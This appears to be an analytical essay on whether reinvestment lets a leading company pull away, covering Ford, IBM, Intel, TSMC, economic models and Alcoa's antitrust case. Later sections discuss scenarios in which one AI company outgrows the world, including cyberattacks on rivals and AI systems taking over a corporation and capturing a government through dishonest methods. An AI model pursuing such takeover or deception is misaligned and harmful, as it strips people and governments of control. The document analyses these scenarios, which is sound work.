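TSMC built its lead by reinvesting much of its earnings in factories for nearly four decades. Ford, IBM and Intel also reinvested enormous sums, and each led its industry for at least ten years. All three later lost ground to companies that had been much smaller.

### How experience lowers costs

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time cumulative output doubled. Economists call this pattern the learning curve:

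unit cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b)

If unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, b is 0.32. Suppose the leader has built 400,000 units and can now make one for $100. A rival that has built 100,000 is two doublings behind, so its unit cost is $100 / (0.8 × 0.8) = $156. At a market price of $120, the leader earns $20 a unit to reinvest, and the rival loses $36.

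The cost gap depends only on the ratio between the two companies' cumulative output. If both double their totals, the rival's costs stay 56% higher. But if each builds another 400,000 units, the totals become 800,000 and 500,000, and the gap shrinks to 16%. A rival that can afford to match the leader's current sales will therefore lose most of its cost disadvantage, even though its total output never catches up.

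Companies also learn from each other. Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied computer memory chips and found that costs fell about 20% per doubling, and that a firm learned about a third as much from a unit made by another company as from one it made itself. With that much spillover, the original 56% handicap would be only about 22%. Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next, which gives followers a new chance every few years.

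### Ford: an unmatched cost lead until 1926

Ford began selling the Model T in October 1908 and installed a moving assembly line in 1913. *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025) reports that the labour needed to build a chassis fell that year from 12.5 hours to 2 hours and 38 minutes. In 1914 Ford made 20 cars per employee, compared with 4.3 for all other American carmakers combined.

Ford used the savings to cut prices. After inflation, the price of a Model T halved between 1909 and 1915 and halved again by 1921. Cumulative output rose from about 10,700 cars to 5 million, or almost nine doublings, so the real price fell by 14% to 15% per doubling. Experience explains only part of the decline, since a larger factory and better machines would have lowered costs anyway.

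Ford funded most of its expansion from profits. It earned about $60 million on sales of $207 million in the year to July 1916, according to the court record in a suit brought by the Dodge brothers, two shareholders who had started a competing car company. Ford planned to pay only its regular dividend of $1.2 million and keep the other 98% of the profit, equal to 28% of sales. The court let Ford expand but made it pay shareholders $19.3 million.

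By 1921 Ford had about 60% of the American car and truck market and Chevrolet about 4%. Alfred Sloan, then president of General Motors, later wrote that it would have been "suicidal to compete with him head on". General Motors instead offered more comfortable cars, changed its models often and lent buyers the money to pay for them. It also offered more variety than Ford, which sold the Model T only in black from 1914 to 1925.

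Ford's cost lead disappeared too. Eli and colleagues cite an estimate that Chevrolet roughly matched Ford's unit costs in 1926 or 1927. By then Chevrolet had built about a fifth as many cars as Ford, so if its costs had fallen with cumulative output as the Model T's did, they would have been around 40% higher than Ford's. Chevrolet had help from William Knudsen, who had run much of Ford's production before moving to General Motors in 1922.

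Ford stopped making the Model T in May 1927 and closed its main assembly lines for about half a year to prepare a replacement. Chevrolet outsold it that year. Ford came first again in 1929 and 1930, but never regained its earlier dominance. In a 1974 article summarised in AcaWiki's *Limits of the learning curve*, Abernathy and Wayne blamed Ford's focus on cutting costs. They argued that such a focus makes a company less able to innovate or to respond when its competitors do.

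In 1926, half of all cars on American roads were Fords, but the company's share of new sales had already fallen well below its peak. The number of Fords in use therefore made the company's lead look strongest just as it was ending. The lead was also weaker abroad, where tariffs and expensive local production made a Model T cost roughly 20% to 150% more.

### IBM: a lead that customers could not easily leave

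In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same software. IBM's chairman, Thomas Watson Jr., later put the cost at $750 million for engineering and $4.5 billion for factories, equipment and rental machines. IBM's revenue in 1964 was $3.2 billion, and the programme took about a third of the company's revenue over four years.

IBM already had about 70% of the American computer market by value, and it still had about that share at the end of the decade. The investment preserved the ratio between IBM and its rivals, but the market was growing quickly, so the absolute gap widened greatly. Computers also became much cheaper for the work they did. The economist Gregory Chow estimated that their price, adjusted for performance, fell by about a fifth each year in the early 1960s.

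General Electric left the computer business in 1970 and RCA in 1971. Customers had written programs for IBM's System/360 and would have had to rewrite them for most other machines. But competitors could build machines that ran the same programs. Gene Amdahl, one of the system's chief designers, left IBM in 1970, and five years later his new company delivered a large computer that ran IBM's software, so IBM's customers could switch to it without rewriting anything.

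IBM has kept its lead in mainframes, the large computers descended from System/360, for about sixty years, but it lost its lead in computing as a whole as demand moved to smaller machines. When IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Other manufacturers could buy both, and they soon sold compatible machines for less. IBM lost $13 billion over 1992 and 1993.

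### Intel: the larger budget that lost

IBM had required Intel to let other companies manufacture its early processors, so that supply would not depend on a single factory. In 1985 Intel refused to license its new 386 processor to other manufacturers. AMD, which had been making earlier Intel designs, did not sell its own version until 1991. The delay of more than five years gave Intel time to charge high prices and invest the proceeds in the next two generations of processors.

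According to its annual report, Intel spent $3.6 billion on factories and equipment in 1995 and $1.3 billion on research, together 30% of its revenue. It usually held around 80% of the market for PC processors over the next two decades. Its manufacturing was the most advanced in the world, and in 2011 it began producing a new type of transistor about three years before its competitors.

Intel then planned a very large improvement for its next major process, which it called 10 nanometres. It expected volume production around 2016 but did not achieve it until 2019. TSMC took smaller steps and began mass production of a comparable process in 2018. The two companies' accounts for that year show that Intel had not stopped reinvesting:

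| 2018 | Intel | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $70.8bn | $34.2bn |
| Factories and equipment | $15.2bn | $10.5bn |
| Research and development | $13.5bn | $2.9bn |
| Share of revenue reinvested | 41% | 39% |

Intel spent more than twice as much as TSMC in total, although its research budget also covered chip design, which TSMC leaves to its customers. TSMC had the advantage in experience because it made processors for smartphones, which outsold PCs by more than five to one. Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, told *The Atlantic* in 2013 that Intel had turned down the chance to supply the first iPhone because he expected to lose money on the chips.

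AMD had TSMC make its newest processors, which gave it access to factories it could never have afforded. Its share of the server processor market rose from under 1% in 2017 to about a quarter in 2024. Intel's gross margin, the part of revenue left after production costs, fell from 62% in 2018 to 33% in 2024.

### TSMC: a lead that is still growing

When Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, with money from Taiwan's government and the Dutch company Philips, most chip companies designed and manufactured their own products. TSMC would only manufacture, so it could pool orders from many competing designers, and none of them had to fear that it would launch a rival chip.

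TSMC spent about 45% of its revenue on factories and equipment in 2010, 53% in 2021 and 33% in 2025. The share fell after 2021 only because revenue grew faster than spending, which reached $41 billion in 2025. TSMC had about half the market for contract chip making through most of the 2010s and about 70% in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. TSMC doesn't publish unit costs. Newer wafers cost more to make, but each holds many more transistors, and the company's gross margin rose from 49% in 2010 to about 60% in 2025.

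TSMC's lead was not always secure. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung, which brought a new generation of transistors to market slightly before TSMC in 2015. Apple split its orders for that year's iPhone processor between the two companies, then gave TSMC the whole order for the next one.

Since then most potential followers have given up. GlobalFoundries, one of the last companies trying to match TSMC's best process, stopped in 2018 because of the expense. Only Samsung and Intel still compete at that level. TSMC has been the largest contract manufacturer since the industry began, but it has led Intel in technology only since about 2018.

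### When theory expects the leader to pull away

Economists have tried to explain why some leaders pull away and others don't. In Cabral and Riordan's 1994 model, two companies on the same learning curve compete for one buyer at a time. A sale earns money, lowers the winner's future costs and prevents the rival from lowering its own. Athey and Schmutzler point out in *Investment and market dominance* (2001) that in this model the leader always competes harder for the next sale, even though the follower may have more left to learn.

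However, the model assumes that learning ends after a certain number of units, so a follower that survives until then has the same costs as the leader. Ford's history fits this fairly well. It pulled ahead of its rivals while it was still finding large savings, and lost its advantage once Chevrolet had found most of them too.

*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) finds, more generally, that competition between two companies tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profit. Suppose two equal companies earn 4 each, but would earn 9 and 1 if one pulled ahead. The leader would gain 5 and the follower would lose 3, so the leader will spend more to pull ahead than the follower will to prevent it. If the unequal profits were 6 and 1, the leader would gain only 2 while the follower would still lose 3, so the follower would spend more.

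Combined profit also depends on the cost of the effort, and both companies can spend less once a race ends. TSMC and GlobalFoundries fit this reasonably well, because GlobalFoundries saved billions by leaving the race and TSMC had one fewer competitor. But expectations can reverse the result. Budd and colleagues found cases in which the follower works harder than the leader, even though everything else favours the leader, because the patterns of effort and leadership reinforce each other.

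Athey and Schmutzler's explanation begins with size. If an improvement saves $10 a unit, it is worth $10 million to a company that sells a million units and $1 million to one that sells 100,000. At a cost of $5 million, only the larger company will pay for it. The leader invests more under four conditions:

- its own earlier progress makes further investment more valuable;
- the more progress a company's rival has made, the less that company gains from investing;
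- investment by one company reduces the return on investment by the others;
- investment doesn't cost the leader much more than it costs a follower.

The last condition failed at Ford, where a new model would have meant replacing an entire system of specialised machines, while Chevrolet had much less to replace. It also failed at Intel, where attempting an unusually large improvement caused years of delay.

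A leader that always invests more than its follower can still lose its lead if its technology becomes obsolete. Suppose the leader's technology is 10 points ahead, and it adds 2 points more than the follower each year. If nothing becomes obsolete, the gap grows to 12 and then 14. If half of each company's technology becomes obsolete every year, the gap shrinks to 7, then 5.5, and eventually settles at 4. Athey and Schmutzler warn that market shares could become equal in such an industry.

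Loyal customers can also weaken a leader. In a model by Beggs and Klemperer that Athey and Schmutzler discuss, customers find it costly to switch, and the gap between the companies tends to close because the one with more existing customers gains more from charging them a high price, which leaves new customers to its rival. IBM partly fit this pattern in the 1970s, when makers of compatible equipment undercut it.

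| Theory | Leader pulls away if | Follower catches up if | Closest historical match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabral and Riordan | It can still cut costs by selling more | Learning runs out while the follower is still in business | Ford, before and after the early 1920s |
| Budd and colleagues | Unequal companies earn more in total than equal ones | Equal companies earn more in total, or expectations favour the follower | TSMC after 2018, for the leader |
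| Athey and Schmutzler | Its size makes each improvement worth more | Improvement costs the leader more, or old investment loses value quickly | Intel, before and after about 2016 |

These matches are loose because most of the models have two companies with similar products, whereas General Motors, personal computer makers and TSMC all succeeded partly by serving customers differently. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, explains why a follower might do this. If it copies the leader's research, the two succeed or fail together and the gap never closes, so it may prefer a different approach even if that approach is less promising.

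For example, suppose the leader's approach has a 50% chance of producing an advance this year and the alternative has a 45% chance. A follower that chooses the alternative has a 22.5% chance of succeeding while the leader fails, and a 27.5% chance of the reverse. On average the follower falls slightly further behind, but it now has a chance of catching up. In Cabral's model, a leader that is far ahead prefers an approach similar to the follower's. Intel did the opposite when it attempted a bigger jump than TSMC.

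### How often leaders stay first

Ford, IBM, Intel and TSMC are famous because they dominated their industries, so they can't show how often reinvestment leads to dominance. Companies that reinvested everything and failed early are mostly forgotten. The same selection bias once affected a well-known claim that 19 of 25 leading consumer brands in 1923 were still first sixty years later. Peter Golder checked about a hundred product categories in a 2000 study and found that fewer than a quarter of the 1923 leaders were still first in 1997. That is equivalent to about a 2% chance of losing the lead each year, in slow-changing products such as soap and breakfast cereal.

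A long lead doesn't prove that the leader has any continuing advantage. In *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, Sutton (2004) objects that economists had called leads long or short without a benchmark. He proposes one in which market shares change at random and being ahead neither helps nor hurts.

Random changes can leave the same company in front for a long time. Suppose a leader is 10 percentage points ahead of its nearest rival, and the gap typically moves by 2 points a year in either direction. The leader has about a 68% chance of staying ahead throughout the next 25 years. This requires no learning curve, loyal customers or superior management, only a starting gap that is large relative to the yearly changes.

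Sutton applied the benchmark to 45 Japanese manufacturing industries over 23 years. The published version, *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (Sutton, 2007), reports that leaders in at least some of these industries lasted longer than chance would predict. Something was therefore helping those leaders, but the result doesn't show that it was reinvestment. Sutton also found very different patterns in industries that looked alike, and sometimes in the same industry at different times.

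His benchmark treats changes in the leading companies' market shares as independent of each other. This was a poor approximation in four highly concentrated industries, so the benchmark might also work badly for frontier AI, where a few developers take customers directly from one another.

An industry's leading companies can also change places while the industry stays equally concentrated. Davies and Geroski (2000), in *Changes In Concentration, Turbulence, And The Dynamics Of Market Shares*, followed more than 200 leading British companies from 1979 to 1986 and found that concentration was usually fairly stable despite considerable movement in individual market shares. Even if only a few AI developers can afford to work at the frontier, the leader among them could still change before long.

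### How quickly these leads formed and faded

The four leaders grew much more slowly than AI developers have:

| Company and measure | Period | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, Model Ts produced | 1909 to 1913 | 16x | 2.0x |
| Ford, Model Ts produced | 1913 to 1923 | 12x | 1.3x |
| IBM, revenue | 1964 to 1970 | 2.3x | 1.15x |
| Intel, revenue | 1985 to 1995 | 12x | 1.3x |
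| TSMC, revenue | 2010 to 2025 | 9x | 1.16x |
| OpenAI, compute | 2023 to 2025 | 9.5x | 3.1x |

OpenAI's compute grew about as much in two years as TSMC's revenue did in fifteen. An AI developer could therefore reach a dominant size much sooner than any of these companies did if its rivals were as slow to respond, but rivals in AI have responded far more quickly.

Ford's annual output grew about eightfold between 1914 and 1923, and its competitors still couldn't match its costs. An AI developer whose compute triples every year would have eight times as much in just under two years. But other developers have usually matched OpenAI's record models within two to four months, when that developer's compute would have grown by only 20% to 44%. Matching a test score is easier than matching a factory's costs, so the comparison probably exaggerates how fully rivals have caught up. Even so, AI developers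 have had much less time to reinvest the profits from an advantage before someone copied it. No recent model has had a lead comparable to the five years Intel had before AMD sold its own 386.

Rapid growth also makes an early stock of hardware less valuable. If a developer triples its compute every year, two-thirds of what it has is less than a year old, and eight-ninths is less than two years old. Nvidia introduces a faster generation of AI chips about once a year, so the older chips are also less efficient. TSMC can keep earning money for a decade or more from a factory it has already paid for, because many customers don't need the newest process. An AI developer has to keep competing for new chips, and its rivals can get them too if investors supply the money.

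AI developers also rent most of their compute. Ford owned the factories it expanded, but much of what Anthropic spends goes to cloud companies, which can rent their next data centre to someone else. Rented capacity can be very useful to a follower, as it was to AMD when TSMC made its chips.

A leading AI developer can keep its best model for its own researchers to use in building the next one, an advantage that Ford, IBM and Intel lacked. Ford couldn't use a Model T to design its successor. Engineers at IBM and Intel did use computers to design better ones, but competitors could buy similar machines. METR's study suggests that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress. In Athey and Schmutzler's terms, past progress would then make the leader's next investment more productive as well as more profitable. Ford's lead only made its investments more profitable, because it could spread the cost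 of an improvement over more cars.

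## Could one AI company outgrow the rest of the world?

Ford, IBM, Intel and TSMC each dominated an industry, but none came close to outgrowing the rest of the economy. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson considers whether AGI could let one country, or even one company, produce more than the rest of the world combined. He calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative. He assumes AGI can do physical work, through robots, as well as mental work.

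### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and when two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. Davidson expects AGI to change this, because a country could then turn output directly into labour by building robots and AI systems, and what they produced would pay for more of them. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

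He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the size of an economy at the start, Y is its size after t years, and k is a constant. This is the earlier growth equation for compute, dC/dt = aC^(1+e), applied to output with e equal to 1, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If k is 0.02 and the starting sizes are 2 and 1, the larger economy grows 4% a year at first and the smaller one 2%:

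| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.67 | 6.0 | 86% |
| 24 | 50 | 1.92 | 26 | 96% |

In year 25 the larger economy would become infinite, so the equation can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth. The smaller economy stays exactly 25 years behind. An e of 1 is also far above the 0.1 in the earlier example, though any value above zero would eventually make the ratio just as large if growth could keep accelerating.

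The leader can come to dominate even if growth never approaches infinity. Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3% a year. If both later speed up until they double every two years, and the smaller one is still 14 years behind, the leader will be seven doublings ahead. It will then be 128 times larger and produce over 99% of their combined output. Davidson thinks that at the limits of technology an economy might double in weeks.

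### Davidson's four objections for countries

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with the countries that produce the other 75%, and they kept trading with each other, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

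Davidson thinks the United States could outgrow the rest of the world through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be a little over 70%. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and reached only 8% of world output. The United States and its allies already produce about half of world output. Davidson's rounded figures for them add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia stayed out.

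His second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, and different countries perform many of the other steps. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually. When economies double every year or faster, a country soon makes up for such a loss, so he isn't convinced. But his example assumes that every country loses the same fraction of its output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production and the others lost only one-third, its share would fall to 43%.

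Davidson finds diffusion much harder to dismiss. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century by adopting technology that other countries had developed. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so competing American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad. Their AI might show workers in German factories how to build advanced robots, and those robots would then build the next generation there.

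To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that make American companies richer. Davidson thinks this might happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls to shut out authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government. He concludes that a leader with over half of world output could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He is more uncertain about this than about any other part of the argument.

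Finally, outgrowing the world might set a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter a bloc that shares an ideology, or a single country, whose government can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

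A lead gained this way could still be temporary, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make it permanent by claiming resources in space, which has far more of them than the Earth. For example, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it would keep that share even after everyone had the same technology.

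### How a company might monopolise frontier AI

A company is far smaller than a country but easier to coordinate. It can refuse sales that would help its rivals, so Davidson expects diffusion to be less of a problem for a company than for a country. In his scenario, the company is the first to automate AI research, makes a burst of progress, and then buys the vast majority of the world's AI compute, either because its demonstrations attract the most investment or because its better software makes each chip more productive. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. If AI ends up doing far more of the world's thinking than people do, a company with the only frontier AI would control nearly all mental work.

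No company is close to owning or renting most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025 at 10% to 15%. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta together probably had less than half. In an example Epoch uses to show how this could change, two leading developers start with 20% between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and roughly 80% within five. At the same rates, a single company that started at 12% would need about five years to pass half. Suppliers also have reasons to keep several customers, which the company would have to overcome.

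*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes a very powerful leading company with much less compute than that. In *Compute Forecast*, written for the scenario, Dean (2025) projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. He expected the leading company's share to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20%, giving it about 40 times as much compute as before. One or two rivals would have similar shares.

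In the scenario, the leading company shifts most of this compute towards research. By late 2027 it uses about 35% for experiments and 20% to generate training data. Another 6% is enough to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. In thinking time alone, that equals 50 million people. But a rival with half the compute could run half a million copies of an equally good model, so the leader's advantage must come mainly from having the better model first.

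Some of Dean's forecasts have held up. He projected that the world would have the equivalent of 18 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then. He also expected the leading company's revenue run rate to reach $50 billion by the end of 2026, a level that OpenAI has reached and Anthropic has passed. But his figures for automated research depend on *AI 2027*'s assumption of very rapid progress, so these successes are weak evidence that a million superintelligent researchers will exist in 2027.

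Kokotajlo wrote, in a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, that large developers benefit so much from their scale that competition will become more winner-take-all as an intelligence explosion begins. But his group's simulations usually include a leading company and a handful of others close behind, which resembles the present market more than the monopoly in Davidson's scenario.

### The race to build physical capital

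Even a complete monopoly on frontier AI wouldn't be enough for a company to outgrow the rest of the world, because producing goods also takes factories, machines and robots. Davidson values the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output. A company that spent $1 trillion a year could never buy most of it. The company would have to build machines that build more machines, and do so before a competitor developed equally good AI.

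He generously supposes that the company already has $1 trillion of physical capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

That is more than the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. But Davidson himself estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. Reaching $400 trillion would take about 8.6 years, and catching up would take about nine if the rest of the world's capital grew 3% a year.

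The speed the company needs depends heavily on how long its monopoly lasts:

| Length of monopoly | Doubling time needed to grow 400-fold |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 weeks |
| 9 months | 1 month |
| 2 years | 2.8 months |
| 5 years | 7 months |
| 8.6 years | 1 year |

Nine months would be a long monopoly by recent standards, since rivals have usually matched OpenAI's record models much sooner. The starting capital is also larger than any frontier developer could easily afford. Even if Anthropic spent all of the roughly $230 billion in cash it had after its listing on factories and robots, it would need about two more doublings than the company in Davidson's example.

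Davidson later revised the essay to argue for faster doubling. He had based his one-year estimate on the technology available when AGI first arrives. He now thinks the relevant moment is the end of the intelligence explosion in software, when the company's AI would be far more capable and would have had more time to improve robots. Its rivals would catch up only after software progress slowed, so that is when the race to build physical capital would matter most.

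In a discussion of the essay, Davidson suggested that the most plausible way for one company to outgrow the world starts with a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and a robot population that doubles every month at first and then faster. Six monthly doublings would bring the company's capital to only $16 trillion. If the doubling time halved after every third doubling, it would reach $400 trillion in about five and a half months. The result depends on continued acceleration, for which there is no direct evidence. Davidson said he would still bet against the company, though he found its success more plausible than before.

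Existing manufacturers could slow the leading AI company down or take much of its profit. Davidson pointed out that ASML could demand a large payment for its cooperation, or wait six months and work with the next company to develop similar AI. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hire its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson thought that going to the suppliers would delay the leader by months, because ASML had accumulated its equipment over many years of their production. If the next company were only six months behind, it could catch up during that delay.

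They also disagreed about how quickly robots could multiply. Kokotajlo thought there was between a 5% and 50% chance that superintelligent AI could design and build molecular machines within three months. He argued that many real technologies would have sounded just as strange to people a few generations earlier. His argument is a reason not to rule the scenario out, but it doesn't make any particular doubling time likely.

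### The older dispute about a decisive lead

Researchers had argued for years about whether one AI project could pull ahead of everyone else. In 2014, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as any military, technological or economic lead that allows world domination. Many people associated the idea with a sudden takeoff, in which one project's AI improved itself before anyone could respond. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slower takeoff would be more likely to leave several powerful groups, because developers would license their AI and competitors would have time to catch up.

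In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that even gradual progress could put one project in control. He adopted a prediction from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo believed that a 30-year technological lead had several times been enough for one country to defeat the rest of the world. He thought the Germany of 1939, for instance, could have conquered the world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of four months to three years might have the same effect.

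He thought a company could keep such a lead by using everyone else's published discoveries while hiding its own, because spying and leaks would speed up less than research. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world under these conditions. One reader objected that the German army of 1939, if moved to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the 1910 economy couldn't produce enough. Likewise, even a very advanced company may depend on supplies from the less advanced world around it.

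Christiano made a similar point about AI companies. A project needs chips, energy and other companies' technology, and it pays for them by selling its own technology, so projects that trade would grow faster than one that keeps everything to itself. A project with more compute than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, which would make it more like a coalition of states than a company. Christiano thought a small project could buy a decisive amount of compute only if markets badly undervalued it, and that anyone who expected this should explain why markets would fail so badly. He accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war.

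Kokotajlo answered that investors sometimes support unprofitable AI companies for years. Another participant, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could sell services without revealing how they worked, as Google does with its search engine. Both points have proved partly right. Anthropic and OpenAI have relied heavily on investors, but they still need to sell their models, and rivals have learned from the models' outputs.

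The chip shortage is mixed evidence for Christiano's argument. TSMC sells capacity for less than it could charge, but it also rations that capacity, so no leader has been able to buy most of the world's compute cheaply.

Kokotajlo later withdrew his original argument because he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time, a mistake he thought none of his critics had noticed. Suppose a company is 100 discoveries ahead in a field that makes 100 a year, so its lead is one year. If research becomes ten times as fast for everyone, the same 100 discoveries are a lead of only about five weeks. To keep a one-year lead, the company would have to hide 1,000 discoveries. That would be very hard if most of the discoveries it used came from elsewhere and were available to everyone.

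He still believed that a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive advantage, for instance if one company did 30% of the most important research. Time also may not be the right measure of a lead. If 100 secret discoveries are enough to defeat a rival, they may be just as useful when the rival is only five weeks behind, provided the leader can act on them in that time. A company racing to build factories would probably need a longer lead.

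### From economic size to power over others

Bostrom's definition requires the ability to dominate, which a large economy doesn't guarantee. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised this problem with Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that an economy far ahead of all others would probably develop the technology to disable its opponents' weapons. That is possible, but it adds a military step to a scenario that was supposed to work without aggression.

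A company would begin in a weaker position than a country. It has no army, and the government of the place where it builds factories and data centres can tax, regulate or seize them. If it manufactured abroad, as Davidson expects AI companies to do, several governments would have that power. Owning most of the world's capital would give the company little power if those governments stopped enforcing its property rights.

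The company could gain power over others by controlling things they can't do without. If hospitals, banks and armies ran on its AI, it could threaten to withdraw the service or offer better terms to those who cooperated. It could also produce weapons and robots, since factories that build industrial machines quickly could probably build military ones too. Either approach would require far less than half of world output. A company that supplied only AI for defence and government could have enormous influence even if the rest of the economy were much larger.

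Such power could also belong to very few people. Leaders normally depend on many employees, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If obedient AI systems replaced them, the people in charge of the AI would need much less cooperation. Davidson raises this possibility for a group that takes over a country, and it applies at least as strongly to a company where one person or a few founders control most of the votes.

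### Would governments stop it?

Davidson considers a company outgrowing the world plausible but unlikely, partly because governments would have to let it happen. This assumption is the hardest to meet. Better AI could help the company improve its robots or replace a supplier, but every improvement would also make the company more threatening to the state. Forethought notes that governments would have very strong national security reasons to intervene, because the company could turn its industrial strength into military strength.

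The physical stage of the plan would also be impossible to hide. Few outsiders might know how far an intelligence explosion inside data centres had gone, but hundreds of trillions of dollars' worth of factories, mines and power plants would need land, materials and shipping on an unprecedented scale. A government could see them without understanding the company's AI, and it could cut off electricity, refuse permits or send in troops. In a race lasting months, even a short interruption could make the company lose its lead. Foreign governments could act too, for instance by stopping mineral exports.

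The main reasons to doubt that a government would intervene are the speed of the company's growth and the government's dependence on it. Nine months is very little time for a court case or a new law. Davidson expects the company to lobby fiercely, fight antitrust action and warn that interfering with it would damage the economy. It would also try to make the government rely on its services. Officials might then hesitate to shut down the AI that ran their own departments, especially if a rival country were only slightly behind.

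A government might also prefer to join the leader. Kokotajlo can easily imagine a proposal to combine all American compute in one national project to beat China. The company with the best models would naturally run it. Its rivals would lose their chips, and the company would gain most of the country's compute without outbidding anyone. Dean projects that Chinese companies' separate AI work would similarly become a single national effort.

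Merging with the state would remove several of the obstacles in Davidson's scenario. The state could protect the company from antitrust suits, give it land and power, and restrict what it sold abroad. Davidson thinks a country would need this kind of coordinated effort to limit diffusion. But the company would then no longer be outgrowing the world on its own. Which of the two controlled the other would depend on which could replace the other. A state with several capable developers could dismiss the leading company's managers and continue, while a state that had closed off its alternatives might not be able to.

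Kokotajlo thinks a company could gain this kind of control without fighting the state. In the follow-up to his 2019 argument, he imagined a corporation taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some dishonest methods, all made more effective by AI. He usually assumed that AI systems had already taken over the corporation. If he is right, a company could become too powerful to stop before it owned most of the world's capital, if it had enough influence to keep its own government from acting while other governments were still deciding what to do.

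## Antitrust cases against growing leaders and orders to share technology

A government could take a company to court under competition (antitrust) law long before the company outgrew a national economy. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, makes it illegal to monopolise a market or attempt to do so. Its wording leaves open whether a company breaks the law by simply reinvesting faster than anyone else. Two cases about companies that built factories to meet future demand had opposite outcomes.

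### Alcoa: when expansion counted against the leader

Patents gave the Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, control of American aluminium production until 1909. For the next three decades, it remained the only company making new aluminium in the United States. Its output grew roughly 10% a year, from under 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1934.

The government sued Alcoa in 1937 and lost at trial. Too few Supreme Court justices could hear the appeal, so it went to a lower court, where Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, Hand (1945) first had to define the market. Alcoa's share was over 90% if only new metal counted, 64% if recycled metal was included, and 33% if recycled metal was included but the metal Alcoa used in its own products was not. Hand thought that 90% was enough for a monopoly, 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly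 too little. He chose the first figure, partly because Alcoa had originally produced the metal that others recycled and so had some control over that supply.

Having a monopoly was not an offence in itself. Hand accepted that a company might be the only survivor in its market through "superior skill, foresight and industry", or because the market had room for only one efficient plant. But he did not think this was true of Alcoa, because nothing had forced it to "keep doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". He could think of no more effective way to exclude newcomers than meeting each one with new capacity and an experienced organisation. Alcoa's fairly modest profit of about 10% a year on its capital was no defence.

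Hand did not object to retained earnings. The government argued that profits left in the business came from consumers and shouldn't count as capital when the court measured Alcoa's rate of profit. Hand answered that the money belonged to the shareholders, and that leaving it in the company was no different from investing new money. He objected instead to Alcoa's use of the new capacity to preserve a monopoly.

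The Southern District of New York's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950) notes that the appeals court had also found that Alcoa ran an unlawful price squeeze in aluminium sheet. Alcoa charged competing sheet makers so much for metal, and sold its own sheet so cheaply, that they could hardly make a profit.

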